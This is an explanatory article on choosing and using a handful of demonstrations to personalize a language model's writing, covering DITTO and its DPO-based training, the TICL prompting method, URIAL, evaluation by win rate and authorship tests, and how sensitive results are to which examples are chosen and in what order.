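# Choosing demonstrations for the few-shot alignment of a language model

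## What few-shot alignment is and why examples must be chosen

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, then adjust it until its answers suit people in general. Few-shot alignment then steers the model toward one particular user's preferences, using a handful of examples of what that user wants, usually fewer than ten. "Few-shot" refers to the small number of examples, and "alignment" here means fitting the model's output to what a person wants, in both style and content.

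Few-shot alignment is needed because general models write in a generic voice. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) use email as an example in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. A good email depends on its writer, purpose and reader, but a general model writes them all in much the same style. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes the typical result as a polite message that has lost the writer's humour, casualness and cultural references.

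Writers notice the loss. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. People who let the model write much of the essay rated the result far less in their own voice than people who wrote unaided, though they were about as satisfied with it. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays from 2021. All three models shifted the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions.

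A user who wants something else could describe it. In a study by Shaikh and colleagues, 16 people, many of them doctoral students used to prompting, wrote and refined their own instructions for GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They also supplied four example emails each, then compared the resulting drafts without knowing which method had produced each one. Drafts from GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 51.6% of their comparisons, drafts from the instructions won 46.9%, and drafts with neither won 27.3%. Each method was in 128 comparisons, so the examples won only six more than the instructions. That gap is too small to show that examples work better, but four examples did at least as well as instructions that practised people had revised several times.

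Another option is to rate pairs of drafts, but the usual methods need thousands of ratings or more, which is reasonable for a company with paid raters and impractical for one person. One of the researchers rated 500 pairs, and training on those ratings still did not match DITTO, the team's own training method, using four examples. The data came from a single person, so the exact ratio of ratings to examples means little.

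### Demonstrations and the two ways of using them

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an output that the user wrote, edited or approved as an example of what they want. Editing is a common way to make one. Participants in the email study, for example, could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. The request is the new prompt that the model must answer. The candidate pool is all the available demonstrations, from which someone picks a small set.

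One way to use the set is to paste it into the prompt. Shaikh and colleagues numbered the examples, gave each one's prompt and output, and ended with an instruction to answer the new prompt in the same way. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. A model's use of examples in its prompt is called in-context learning. Its strengths, according to *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), include that it needs no training and works even with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. But long prompts take more computation to process, and results can vary a good deal with the choice and order of the demonstrations.

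The alternative is a short training run on the demonstrations, which changes the weights or, more often, adds a small set of new ones called an adapter. The prompt can then contain only the request. *Small Is Enough* (2026) presents a system that trains a separate adapter for each user. It pairs paragraphs from the user's documents with machine-written versions of the same content, and the adapter learns to turn the machine's version back into the user's. But training requires access to the weights, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns of scarce data and of overfitting, where a model learns incidental features of a few texts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends combining prompts for the immediate context with training for lasting preferences.

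Either way, somebody has to choose the demonstrations, and adding more does not remove the need to choose. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, varied the number of writing samples in the prompt from two to ten and found that their measures of style barely changed.

### Eight emails

The running example is an invented user, Ruth, a doctoral student in biology. Her candidate pool is eight emails she has sent, each paired with a one-line prompt describing its purpose. She wants to give a model four of them.

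| Email | Recipient | Topic | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab mates | Pizza on Friday | Joking, with capitals and exclamation marks |
| 2 | An old friend | A film she has just seen | Joking, full of slang |
| 3 | Lab mates | Whose turn it is to clean the freezer | Casual, two lines long |
| 4 | Her supervisor | Comments on a thesis chapter | Casual, three short questions |
| 5 | Her supervisor | Moving a meeting | Formal, apologises twice |
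| 6 | A professor she has never met | A summer research placement | Formal, one precise question |
| 7 | A conference organiser | A late registration | Formal, one precise question |
| 8 | Her landlord | A broken heater | Formal and firm, with dates |

In all eight emails, Ruth gets to the point in her first sentence. Her request is "Write an email asking my supervisor for a reference for a summer placement." Email 6 matches the request in topic. Emails 4 and 5 match it in recipient but have opposite tones.

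Eight emails give 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 possible sets of four. Order can matter too, and each set can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, which makes 70 × 24 = 1,680 different prompts. A pool of twenty emails would give 4,845 sets and 116,280 prompts. Ruth won't read 70 drafts every time she needs an email, let alone 1,680, so she needs some property of a set that she can check before the model writes anything.

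### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most of the things one can check come down to how alike two texts are, and researchers usually measure that with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. The model's training gives similar texts similar lists, so each text becomes a point in a space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows:

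cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and Ruth's request was (4, 3), email 6 about the placement was (3, 4) and email 2 about the film was (0, 2). For the request and email 6, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. For the request and email 2, the products add up to 0 + 6 = 6 and the arrows have lengths 5 and 2, so the similarity is 6 / 10 = 0.60. By this measure, email 6 is the closer demonstration. Some researchers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so the distances here are 0.04 and 0.40.

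The meaning of "close" depends on how the embedding model was trained. Many embeddings mainly capture meaning, so they would place email 6 near the request because both concern a placement. Others capture style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six style embeddings on Amazon reviews. With the best one, the average cosine distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two reviews by different people. The two ranges overlap, so the measure misjudges some pairs. A style embedding can compare Ruth's emails with one another, but it is of little use for comparing them with her request, a one-line instruction that contains hardly any of her style.

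### How researchers measure success

Comparing two sets of demonstrations requires scoring the drafts they produce. The most common score is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's output. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, so 11 wins, 4 ties and 5 losses in 20 comparisons give a win rate of (11 + 2) / 20 = 65%. The win rate depends on the opponent, because a model that has seen no examples is much easier to beat than one that has seen a good set of four.

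Ruth is the best judge of her emails, and every other measure only approximates her judgment. But human judging is slow, so samples are often small, like the 16 people above, and many experiments use a second language model as the judge. Shaikh and colleagues showed GPT-4 a real text by an author and two drafts, and asked which draft the same person had written. They ran each comparison in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever draft comes first. They also tested GPT-4 on human writing, pairing an author's text with someone else's on the same topic, and it chose correctly 81.8% of the time.

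That check is easier than the task it stands in for. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, found that GPT-4.1 could tell two human authors apart in 81% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 68% when one model wrote both texts, only one of them with a sample of the author's style in the prompt. On that second comparison, the better of two style embeddings reached 57.5%, where chance is 50%. Emails were among the hardest texts to judge. Human annotators also had trouble with style, agreeing less on it (0.64) than on content (0.78).

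Model judges also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to doctors' questions with the names removed. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Those were medical answers, not personal prose, but *MemoryCD* (2026) reports the same bias among GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on personalized product reviews, and found that averaging the three judges reduced it. The bias should affect a comparison between two sets of demonstrations less, since the same model writes both drafts, but a judge that prefers machine-sounding prose could still favour the set that changed the model least.

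Another approach, authorship attribution, identifies which of many known authors wrote a text. A program learns from real samples by each author, and a draft succeeds if the program names the person it was meant to imitate. But such programs also pick up topic. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a summary of an email to write, with either no samples or five samples of the author's writing, and counted a success when the true author was among the program's top five guesses out of 150 authors. The success rate was 60% with samples and 29% without. Random guessing would give about 3%, which suggests that much of the score came from the email's topic. For news articles, the rate without samples was 84%, probably because journalists keep to their own beats.

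Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts. It doesn't need a list of candidate authors, but it can be far too lenient. In the same experiments, about 85% of emails passed as the author's even when the model had seen none of the author's writing, which leaves little room for better demonstrations to raise the score. The measures also contradict each other. With five samples, GPT-4o's emails passed verification 96% of the time, but a detector of machine-written text classified only 17% of them as human-written.

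A model can also do well on verification by copying. For each of 100 authors with an especially steady style, Gupta and Ishihara gave six models current in January 2026 three of the author's reviews and asked for a new one. They counted the new review as a success if its distance from the examples was below 0.265. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and none of the others, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, exceeded 2.5%. But Gemini had copied whole sentences from the examples. The researchers counted about 700 exact matches under each of two prompts, one of which forbade copying, compared with 58 between the authors' own reviews. A model could score well on this test by combining Ruth's old sentences into an email she would never send.

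### Properties of a set

Researchers have proposed several properties that might identify a good set of demonstrations in advance. Informativeness is how much a demonstration narrows down what the user might want. An email that any polite person could have written narrows it very little. Similarity to the request is how close a demonstration is to the new prompt. Email 6, for example, is close in topic. Cohesiveness is how alike the demonstrations are in topic, style or the preference they express. Emails 6, 7 and 8 are cohesive in tone. Diversity is how much the demonstrations differ by some stated measure, and these three emails are diverse in topic. Consistency is whether all the demonstrations could follow from a single preference or rule. Emails 4 and 5 are hard to reconcile with the rule that Ruth's tone depends only on who will read the email.

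## Training a model on a handful of demonstrations

How much these properties matter depends partly on how the model learns from the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) to train a model on fewer than ten demonstrations. The model first trains on the demonstrations alone. It then writes its own responses to the same prompts, and further training makes the user's versions more probable and the model's less probable. Researchers still compare new methods with DITTO, for example in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026).

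### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Given a demonstration's prompt, the model predicts the user's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens the user wrote more probable.

A model trained on only seven texts can soon memorise them, including their incidental details. Shaikh and colleagues therefore stop this stage early, when the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) falls to about 1.00. At that loss, the model typically gives each token in the user's texts a probability of about 37%.

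SFT also gives the model no specific examples of what to avoid. General models strongly tend to open emails with phrases like "I hope this message finds you well", and seven emails without the phrase are only indirect evidence against it. DITTO's second stage provides direct evidence by comparing the user's email with one the model wrote.

### From seven demonstrations to hundreds of comparisons

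The second stage repeats a short cycle:

1. The current model writes ten outputs, called samples, for each demonstration's prompt.
2. The training program pairs up texts written for the same prompt and labels one the winner. The user's demonstration beats every sample, and a sample from a later round beats one from an earlier round.
3. The program updates the model ten times, using about 24 comparisons each time. The cycle then starts again with new samples, until the model has had 40 updates.

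In each batch, 70% of the comparisons are between a demonstration and a current sample, 20% are between a demonstration and an older sample, and 10% are between a later sample and an earlier one. Shaikh and colleagues include the older samples to reduce overfitting, since a model that learns only to avoid its latest mistakes could start repeating earlier ones.

With seven demonstrations, each round produces 7 × 10 = 70 samples, each of which can be compared with a demonstration. Forty updates allow four rounds, giving 280 such comparisons. Samples from different rounds can also be compared with each other. Four rounds form six pairs, and each pair allows 10 × 10 = 100 comparisons per prompt, or 6 × 100 × 7 = 4,200 in all. Seven demonstrations therefore yield 4,480 possible comparisons without any ratings from the user.

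The labels rest on the assumptions that the user's text is better than the model's on average, even if an occasional sample is just as good, and that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues generally observed this improvement but could not guarantee it.

### The DPO loss

The updates use a loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Before DPO, developers usually trained one model to predict people's ratings and then trained the language model to earn high predicted ratings.

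The derivation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it, starts with a reward r(y), a number for how much the user would like output y. Training should increase the reward without moving the model too far from a fixed reference model. The best model under that trade-off gives each output the probability

P_best(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where P_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the output, β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. All the probabilities are for a given prompt. Solving for the reward gives

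r(y) = β log [P_best(y) / P_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. A standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, says that the user prefers output w to output l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Putting the model in training, P, in place of P_best gives the loss for one comparison:

L = −log σ( β log [P(w) / P_ref(w)] − β log [P(l) / P_ref(l)] )

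Here w is the winner and l is the loser. The first term measures how much more probable the winner is than under the reference model, and the second does the same for the loser. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns their difference into a probability. The loss falls as the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's. DITTO uses the model after SFT as the reference and sets β to 0.05.

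Suppose the winner is one of Ruth's emails and the loser is the model's attempt at the same email. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both terms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later the log probability of Ruth's email has risen by 10 and that of the model's attempt has fallen by 10. The difference is then 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × (−10) = 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. In an email of 200 tokens, a rise of 10 makes each token only about 5% more probable on average.

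### Why the choice of demonstrations matters more here

Forty updates of about 24 comparisons each make about 960 comparisons, and demonstrations win about 90% of these, or about 864. Each of the seven demonstrations therefore wins about 123 times. With four demonstrations and the same settings, each would win about 216 times.

Anything the winner and loser share contributes similarly to both terms of the loss and largely cancels out, so training rewards whatever sets the demonstration apart from the samples, whether or not the user cares about it. Ruth apologises twice in email 5, which is about moving a meeting. If she did so only because she had already moved it once, the second apology is weak evidence of how she likes to write. But if the model's samples each contain one apology, the second is on the winning side every time. DITTO has no way to distinguish it from a real habit of hers,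 such as getting to the point in the first sentence, or to discount an email she wrote in a hurry and wouldn't want to repeat.

Fine-tuning on much larger collections shows the same problem. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of imitating 30 literary authors. A model fine-tuned directly on an author's writing scored 53 for style similarity, against 24 for GPT-4 with a prompt. But it also copied more from the author's training texts, scoring 40 out of 100 for overlap in runs of up to four words, against 4 for GPT-4. It was worse at keeping to a requested subject, scoring 60 against almost 100. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the model's internal signals most associated with content, overlap fell to 27 and style similarity rose slightly, to 57. Much of the copying was therefore unnecessary for imitating the style. These models had far more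 text than a handful of emails, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but a smaller set gives a model even less evidence about which features are accidental.

The choice of losing texts matters too. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) also trains on synthetic losing texts, but uses the candidate that its model of the user rates lowest. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) tested methods that use other people's writing as negative examples. In several cases, simple versions of these methods did worse than SFT, probably because they penalised qualities that the users shared. If Ruth and another biologist both write clear sentences, she wouldn't want the model to learn to avoid them.

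### How well DITTO works

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten of student emails and blog posts on controversial topics and ten of news articles. For each author, they trained a separate adapter on seven texts and tested it on prompts from two or three of that author's other texts. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other methods.

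| Method | Model | Student writing | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | GPT-4 | 31.89% | 19.35% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-4 | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral 7B | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| SFT alone | Mistral 7B | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.67% | 82.50% |

DITTO beat both prompting and SFT when all three used the same small model. On the student writing, its lead over GPT-4 with demonstrations was not statistically significant, and it had the best score for only five of the ten authors. SFT's scores there ranged from 18% to 86% across authors, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%.

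The 16-person email study is closer to Ruth's situation, because people judged drafts written for them. Each participant gave two demonstrations for each of two prompts, then compared drafts for two new prompts. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT alone won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt won 51.6%. DITTO's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant.

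The participants changed GPT-4's drafts by an average edit distance of 0.43. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete rewrite. The edits contained a lot of information about what the participants wanted.

One participant's demonstration was a slangy email about the film *Tenet*, with a few words in capitals. When asked for a new email about a recipe, GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt wrote the subject line entirely in capitals and continued in the same style. DITTO's draft was casual and enthusiastic, but much calmer. The researchers picked this example themselves, but it shows how a model can exaggerate an obvious feature of a demonstration.

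Training on seven demonstrations with DITTO took 15 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 2 minutes for SFT. The adapter trained for one author also cut the model's success rate on coding problems from 31% to 13%, although switching the adapter off for coding requests restored it.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out where the gain came from, Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of DITTO at a time and tested each version on the student writing.

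| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between rounds of samples | 68.1% |
| No comparisons with older samples | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8% |

Keeping the reference model fixed mattered most. The researchers suspect that updating it leads to overfitting, because nothing then holds the model near its starting point. Comparisons between rounds added only two points, too little to be sure they help. Drawing ten samples per demonstration gave win rates about 21% higher than drawing two, and made the results more even across authors.

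Fresh samples seemed important in this test but may not be in general. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also used the user's text as the winner and the model's output as the loser, and found no clear advantage in drawing new samples for each pass through the data.

None of these tests compared ways of choosing demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues drew each author's training texts at random. They did a preliminary check of whether more cohesive sets did better, but otherwise left choosing the best set to future work.

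### How many demonstrations are enough

The researchers also trained DITTO on one to seven demonstrations from each student author. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and seven by 15.39%. These are relative gains, so a win rate of 60% with one demonstration would rise to about 69% with seven. The second and third demonstrations produced most of the gain, and the next four together added only 3.5 points to it. Nobody had chosen those four to supply something the first three lacked, so they may have repeated what the first three showed.

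Adding demonstrations has a less consistent effect with prompting. GPT-4's win rate against DITTO tended to rise as its prompt included more demonstrations, but it fluctuated and stayed well below 50%. *Catch Me If You Can?* found little change between two and ten samples. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, tried up to 20 excerpts per author with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and got the best results with five. They suggest that further excerpts may add no new information about style, or may make the prompt too long for such models to use well. Their tasks were short, such as writing headlines and rewording tweets, so five is at best a rough guide for emails.

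Training can apparently make use of more text. The same study focuses on a method that imitates fine-tuning without changing any weights. At each token of an author's text, the method records the gap between the model's prediction and what the author wrote. It then estimates how correcting those gaps would have changed the model's prediction for the current request, and adds that change to the model's scores for the next token. To make this estimate, the researchers run the model ten times with random parts switched off. If two predictions rise and fall together across the runs, a correction to one should carry over to the other.

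With Qwen3-8B, average word overlap with the author's real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.271 for prompting, 0.321 for SFT and 0.335 for the new method. The order was the same with Llama. The comparison is uneven because prompting used five excerpts and SFT used up to 50 texts. But when Zhang and colleagues gave their method half as much text, its score fell to 0.309, and with a quarter, to 0.288.

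Fine-tuning on entire books uses even more text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4o on the work of 30 living authors took, on average, 583 times as many tokens as prompting. Success at that scale is weak evidence that fine-tuning on four emails would work.

### Learning from failed attempts without training

DITTO needs access to a model's weights, which rules out many of the strongest models. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea through the prompt instead. Its method, TICL, sets aside one demonstration, puts others in the prompt and has the model attempt the missing one. The same model then compares its attempt with the user's text, explains how the styles differ and decides whether the attempt is good enough. If it isn't, TICL adds the failed attempt and the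 explanation to the prompt, next to the demonstration they concern. After four passes through the demonstrations, the researchers keep the version of the prompt that did best on separate texts by the user.

For Ruth, the prompt might come to include her email 6, a failed attempt at it, and a note that the attempt included two sentences of compliments, whereas she went straight to her question. With a plain demonstration, the model has to infer which features matter. The note names some of them, though these are also the model's guesses.

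Cho and colleagues used the same two collections as DITTO, also with seven demonstrations per author. They ran TICL on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both released in 2024, while DITTO ran on Mistral 7B. GPT-4o judged which of two texts was closer in style to five samples by the author.

| Method | Against DITTO: student writing | Against DITTO: news | Against the author: student writing | Against the author: news |
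|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demonstrations only | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, demonstrations only | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Much of TICL's large lead over DITTO in win rate comes from the stronger models. Claude beat DITTO easily with only demonstrations in its prompt, and TICL added about five points. The news results need extra caution because Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen some of the articles in its original training.

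The fairer test compares TICL with plain demonstrations on the same model. TICL raised each model's win rate against the student authors' own writing by about ten points. Most of that gain depended on the explanations. Without them, GPT-4o's win rate fell from 31.0% to 23.5% and Claude's from 54.5% to 46.0%.

The failed attempts also have to suit the model. When GPT-4o used the prompt built from Claude's attempts, its win rate fell to 18.3%, lower than with demonstrations alone. In early trials, smaller models such as Mistral 7B kept writing in the style of the attempts marked as bad.

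Cho and colleagues chose the ten writers in each collection whom the judge identified most reliably, with about 97% accuracy, so these writers were unusually easy to recognise. Even so, the judge picked Claude's TICL drafts over the writers' real texts more than half the time. The judge may have favoured drafts that showed a writer's most obvious habits more consistently than the writer's own work, which varies from one text to the next.

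### Where newer models stand

DITTO's results come from 2023 versions of Mistral 7B and GPT-4, which are now old, and Shaikh and colleagues did not test other sizes or families of model. The lead they found over prompting may not hold for a stronger model, as the results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest.

Newer models do not make prompting reliable, though. When Gupta and Ishihara tested models current in January 2026 on product reviews, only Gemini 3 Pro often passed as the author, largely by copying. Claude Opus 4.5's reviews were an average distance of 0.377 from the author's, about the same as the 0.371 between reviews by two different people. Both versions of GPT 5.2 in the study, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were even further away.

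More detailed instructions hardly helped. One prompt asked for a new review in the same style, while the other told the model to match the author's rhythm, vocabulary, tone and level of detail. The longer prompt reduced Claude's average distance only from 0.385 to 0.370 and increased Grok's from 0.447 to 0.532.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Cho and colleagues, in which a much older Claude model came close to the authors' own writing. The two studies used different texts and measures. Cho and colleagues only had GPT-4o choose which of two texts was closer to the author's writing, while Gupta and Ishihara required a draft to fall within a fixed distance of the author's reviews. A draft can pass the first test just by being less generic than the other text and still fail the second.

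## How much the choice matters, and choosing by trial

Shaikh and colleagues drew DITTO's demonstrations at random, so their results don't show how much a well-chosen set would have helped. That depends on sensitivity, the spread of results across possible sets of demonstrations and the orders of each set. If all 1,680 of Ruth's possible prompts led to equally good drafts, she could pick four emails at random, but if the drafts ranged from excellent to useless, finding a good set would be worth some effort.

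Most measurements of sensitivity come from tasks with right answers, such as sorting news articles by topic or solving maths problems, because a program can score thousands of answers quickly.

### Sets and orders

The effect looked enormous in early results. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering the same examples could move a model of the GPT-3 generation from near the best published results to random guessing. This happened at every model size they tried, and a good order for one model was not reliably good for another.

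Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effects of both the choice of examples and their order on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano. For each task, they built ten random sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and tested all 100 prompts on 500 questions. To make the orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set alphabetically and then applied the same shuffle to all of them.

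Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across different orders of the same set of demonstrations, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across sets in the same order, averaged over the orders. Suppose set A scores 70% in one order and 74% in another, while set B scores 60% and 68%. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. Across orders, it is 2 points for A and 4 for B, so order sensitivity is 3 points. Across sets, it is 5 points in the first order and 3 in the second, so selection sensitivity is 4 points, a third higher than order sensitivity in this example.

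Across the real models and tasks, selection sensitivity averaged 2.25 percentage points and order sensitivity 1.97. The choice of demonstrations mattered 9% more than their order when the model picked from a list of labels, and 46% more when it wrote out a solution. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to selection. Part of each figure is chance, since a prompt can happen to suit a few of the 500 questions without being better in general. A spread of about two points is far smaller than the swings seen in 2021, but the models and tasks have also changed.

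An average over hundreds of questions can hide large effects on some of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, tried 1,000 random sets of examples for each test question with Llama 3 8B. When the task was to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for, almost any set worked for 64% of the questions, and almost none worked for 7%. The model got the remaining 28% right with some sets and wrong with others. On a simpler task, judging whether film reviews were positive, almost any set worked for 94% of the reviews.

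A good order is hard to find without a lot of test data. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders, chose the one that did best on a separate group of questions, and came close to the best accuracy any of them could reach. But the results levelled off only once that group contained about 250 questions, and the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another. Ruth has eight emails, so she can't tune the order this way. If she tries two sets in one order each, some of the difference between the drafts will come from the order.

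### Three examples for every request

The strongest evidence that the choice hardly matters comes from general alignment, which aims to make a model helpful to everyone. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) studies base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to answer people. A base model may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. The paper's method, URIAL, puts the same three questions and answers before every request, along with a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote the answers like those of a polished chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where useful, and a short summary.

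In a test of URIAL on 1,000 instructions, OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5. The Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL's three examples, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. The base model averaged 4.64 with a different three examples and 4.62 with eight. The larger Llama 2 70B averaged 4.62 with just one example and 4.74 with three.

That comparison covers only two sets of three examples, and both presumably followed URIAL's style. Style made a large difference. Llama 2 7B scored 3.32 for helpfulness with examples that had plain answers and 4.22 with URIAL.

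URIAL's general instruction could explain some of that gap, but probably not much. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the URIAL prompt and had GPT-4o score the answers to 200 of the same instructions. "Format" here means the labels that mark where a question or answer begins.

| Prompt contains the request and | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
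| Nothing else | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| Format and instruction | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.73 |
| Format, instruction and examples | 4.19 | 4.83 |

The small model with examples beat the model without examples that was ten times its size. With the examples, the instruction and the format added little or nothing.

Huang and colleagues also kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with GPT-4's. The 7B and 13B models did better with the original answers, while the 70B model nearly always did better with GPT-4's. So how the answers are written matters even when the questions stay the same, and the better version depends on the model.

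### Searching for a fourth example

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that most base models with URIAL did worse than their tuned versions on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first part of each question, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL, while its tuned version scored 8.27.

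To narrow the gap, they searched for better examples. They drew 100 candidates from SkillMix, a collection of machine-written questions and answers, and added each in turn to URIAL's three examples. They ran MT-Bench on each of the 100 resulting prompts and kept the candidate with the highest score. They then searched for a fifth example and a sixth in the same way, using only candidates that had already scored reasonably well. This is a greedy search, because it adds the best single example at each step and keeps it in all later steps. Testing every group of three from 100 candidates would have meant 161,700 prompts.

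They then tested the chosen prompts on AlpacaEval, which has 805 other instructions and measures a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B: MT-Bench | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's three | 6.95 | 7.28% | 7.00 | 8.22% |
| One more | 7.61 | 8.61% | 7.52 | 7.53% |
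| Two more | 7.77 | 8.16% | 7.47 | 7.78% |
| Three more | 7.81 | 8.19% | 7.43 | 8.55% |

The fourth example brought most of the gain on MT-Bench, and the next two added 0.2 for Llama and nothing for Mistral. But the search picked its examples by their scores on the same 80 questions, so AlpacaEval is the fairer test. There the fourth example raised Llama's win rate from 7.28% to 8.61% and lowered Mistral's from 8.22% to 7.53%.

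Three random SkillMix examples, without any of URIAL's, gave Llama an average win rate of 11.56% on AlpacaEval. Changing the source of the examples therefore helped more than searching for the best one to add. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, which may have helped because AlpacaEval compared Llama's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

The search also did not find examples that were good for every model. When Zhao and colleagues gave examples chosen for Mistral 7B to two other base models, some scores rose and others fell.

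They also tested whether each answer in the prompt has to be paired with its own question. Earlier work on classification had found that wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the first part of each MT-Bench question, with URIAL's three examples and with the six found by the search.

| Examples in the prompt | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
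| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Answers to questions of other types | 3.73 | 4.36 |

With three examples, the answers alone produced most of the benefit, which suggests that the model mainly picked up their style. But mismatched prompts and answers were usually worse than no examples, and with six examples, shifting each answer to the next prompt nearly ruined the model's performance. Ruth wrote her one-line prompts after the emails, so she should check that each prompt describes its email.

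However, the full URIAL prompt lowered the scores of a model already tuned to follow instructions, which is the kind most people use. The tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 7.92 on the first part of the questions with no examples and 7.58 with the prompt. On the second part, its score fell from 7.18 to 6.48.

### General helpfulness and personal taste

Different sets can be interchangeable for general helpfulness because they all demonstrate the same style of answer. An answer about renewable energy and an answer to a maths puzzle can both show a friendly opening and a numbered list. The model also has little to learn. Lin and colleagues compared tuned models with their base versions token by token, and found that 78% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's most likely token. Most of the large differences were in words that set the tone or structure, such as "However" and "Remember".

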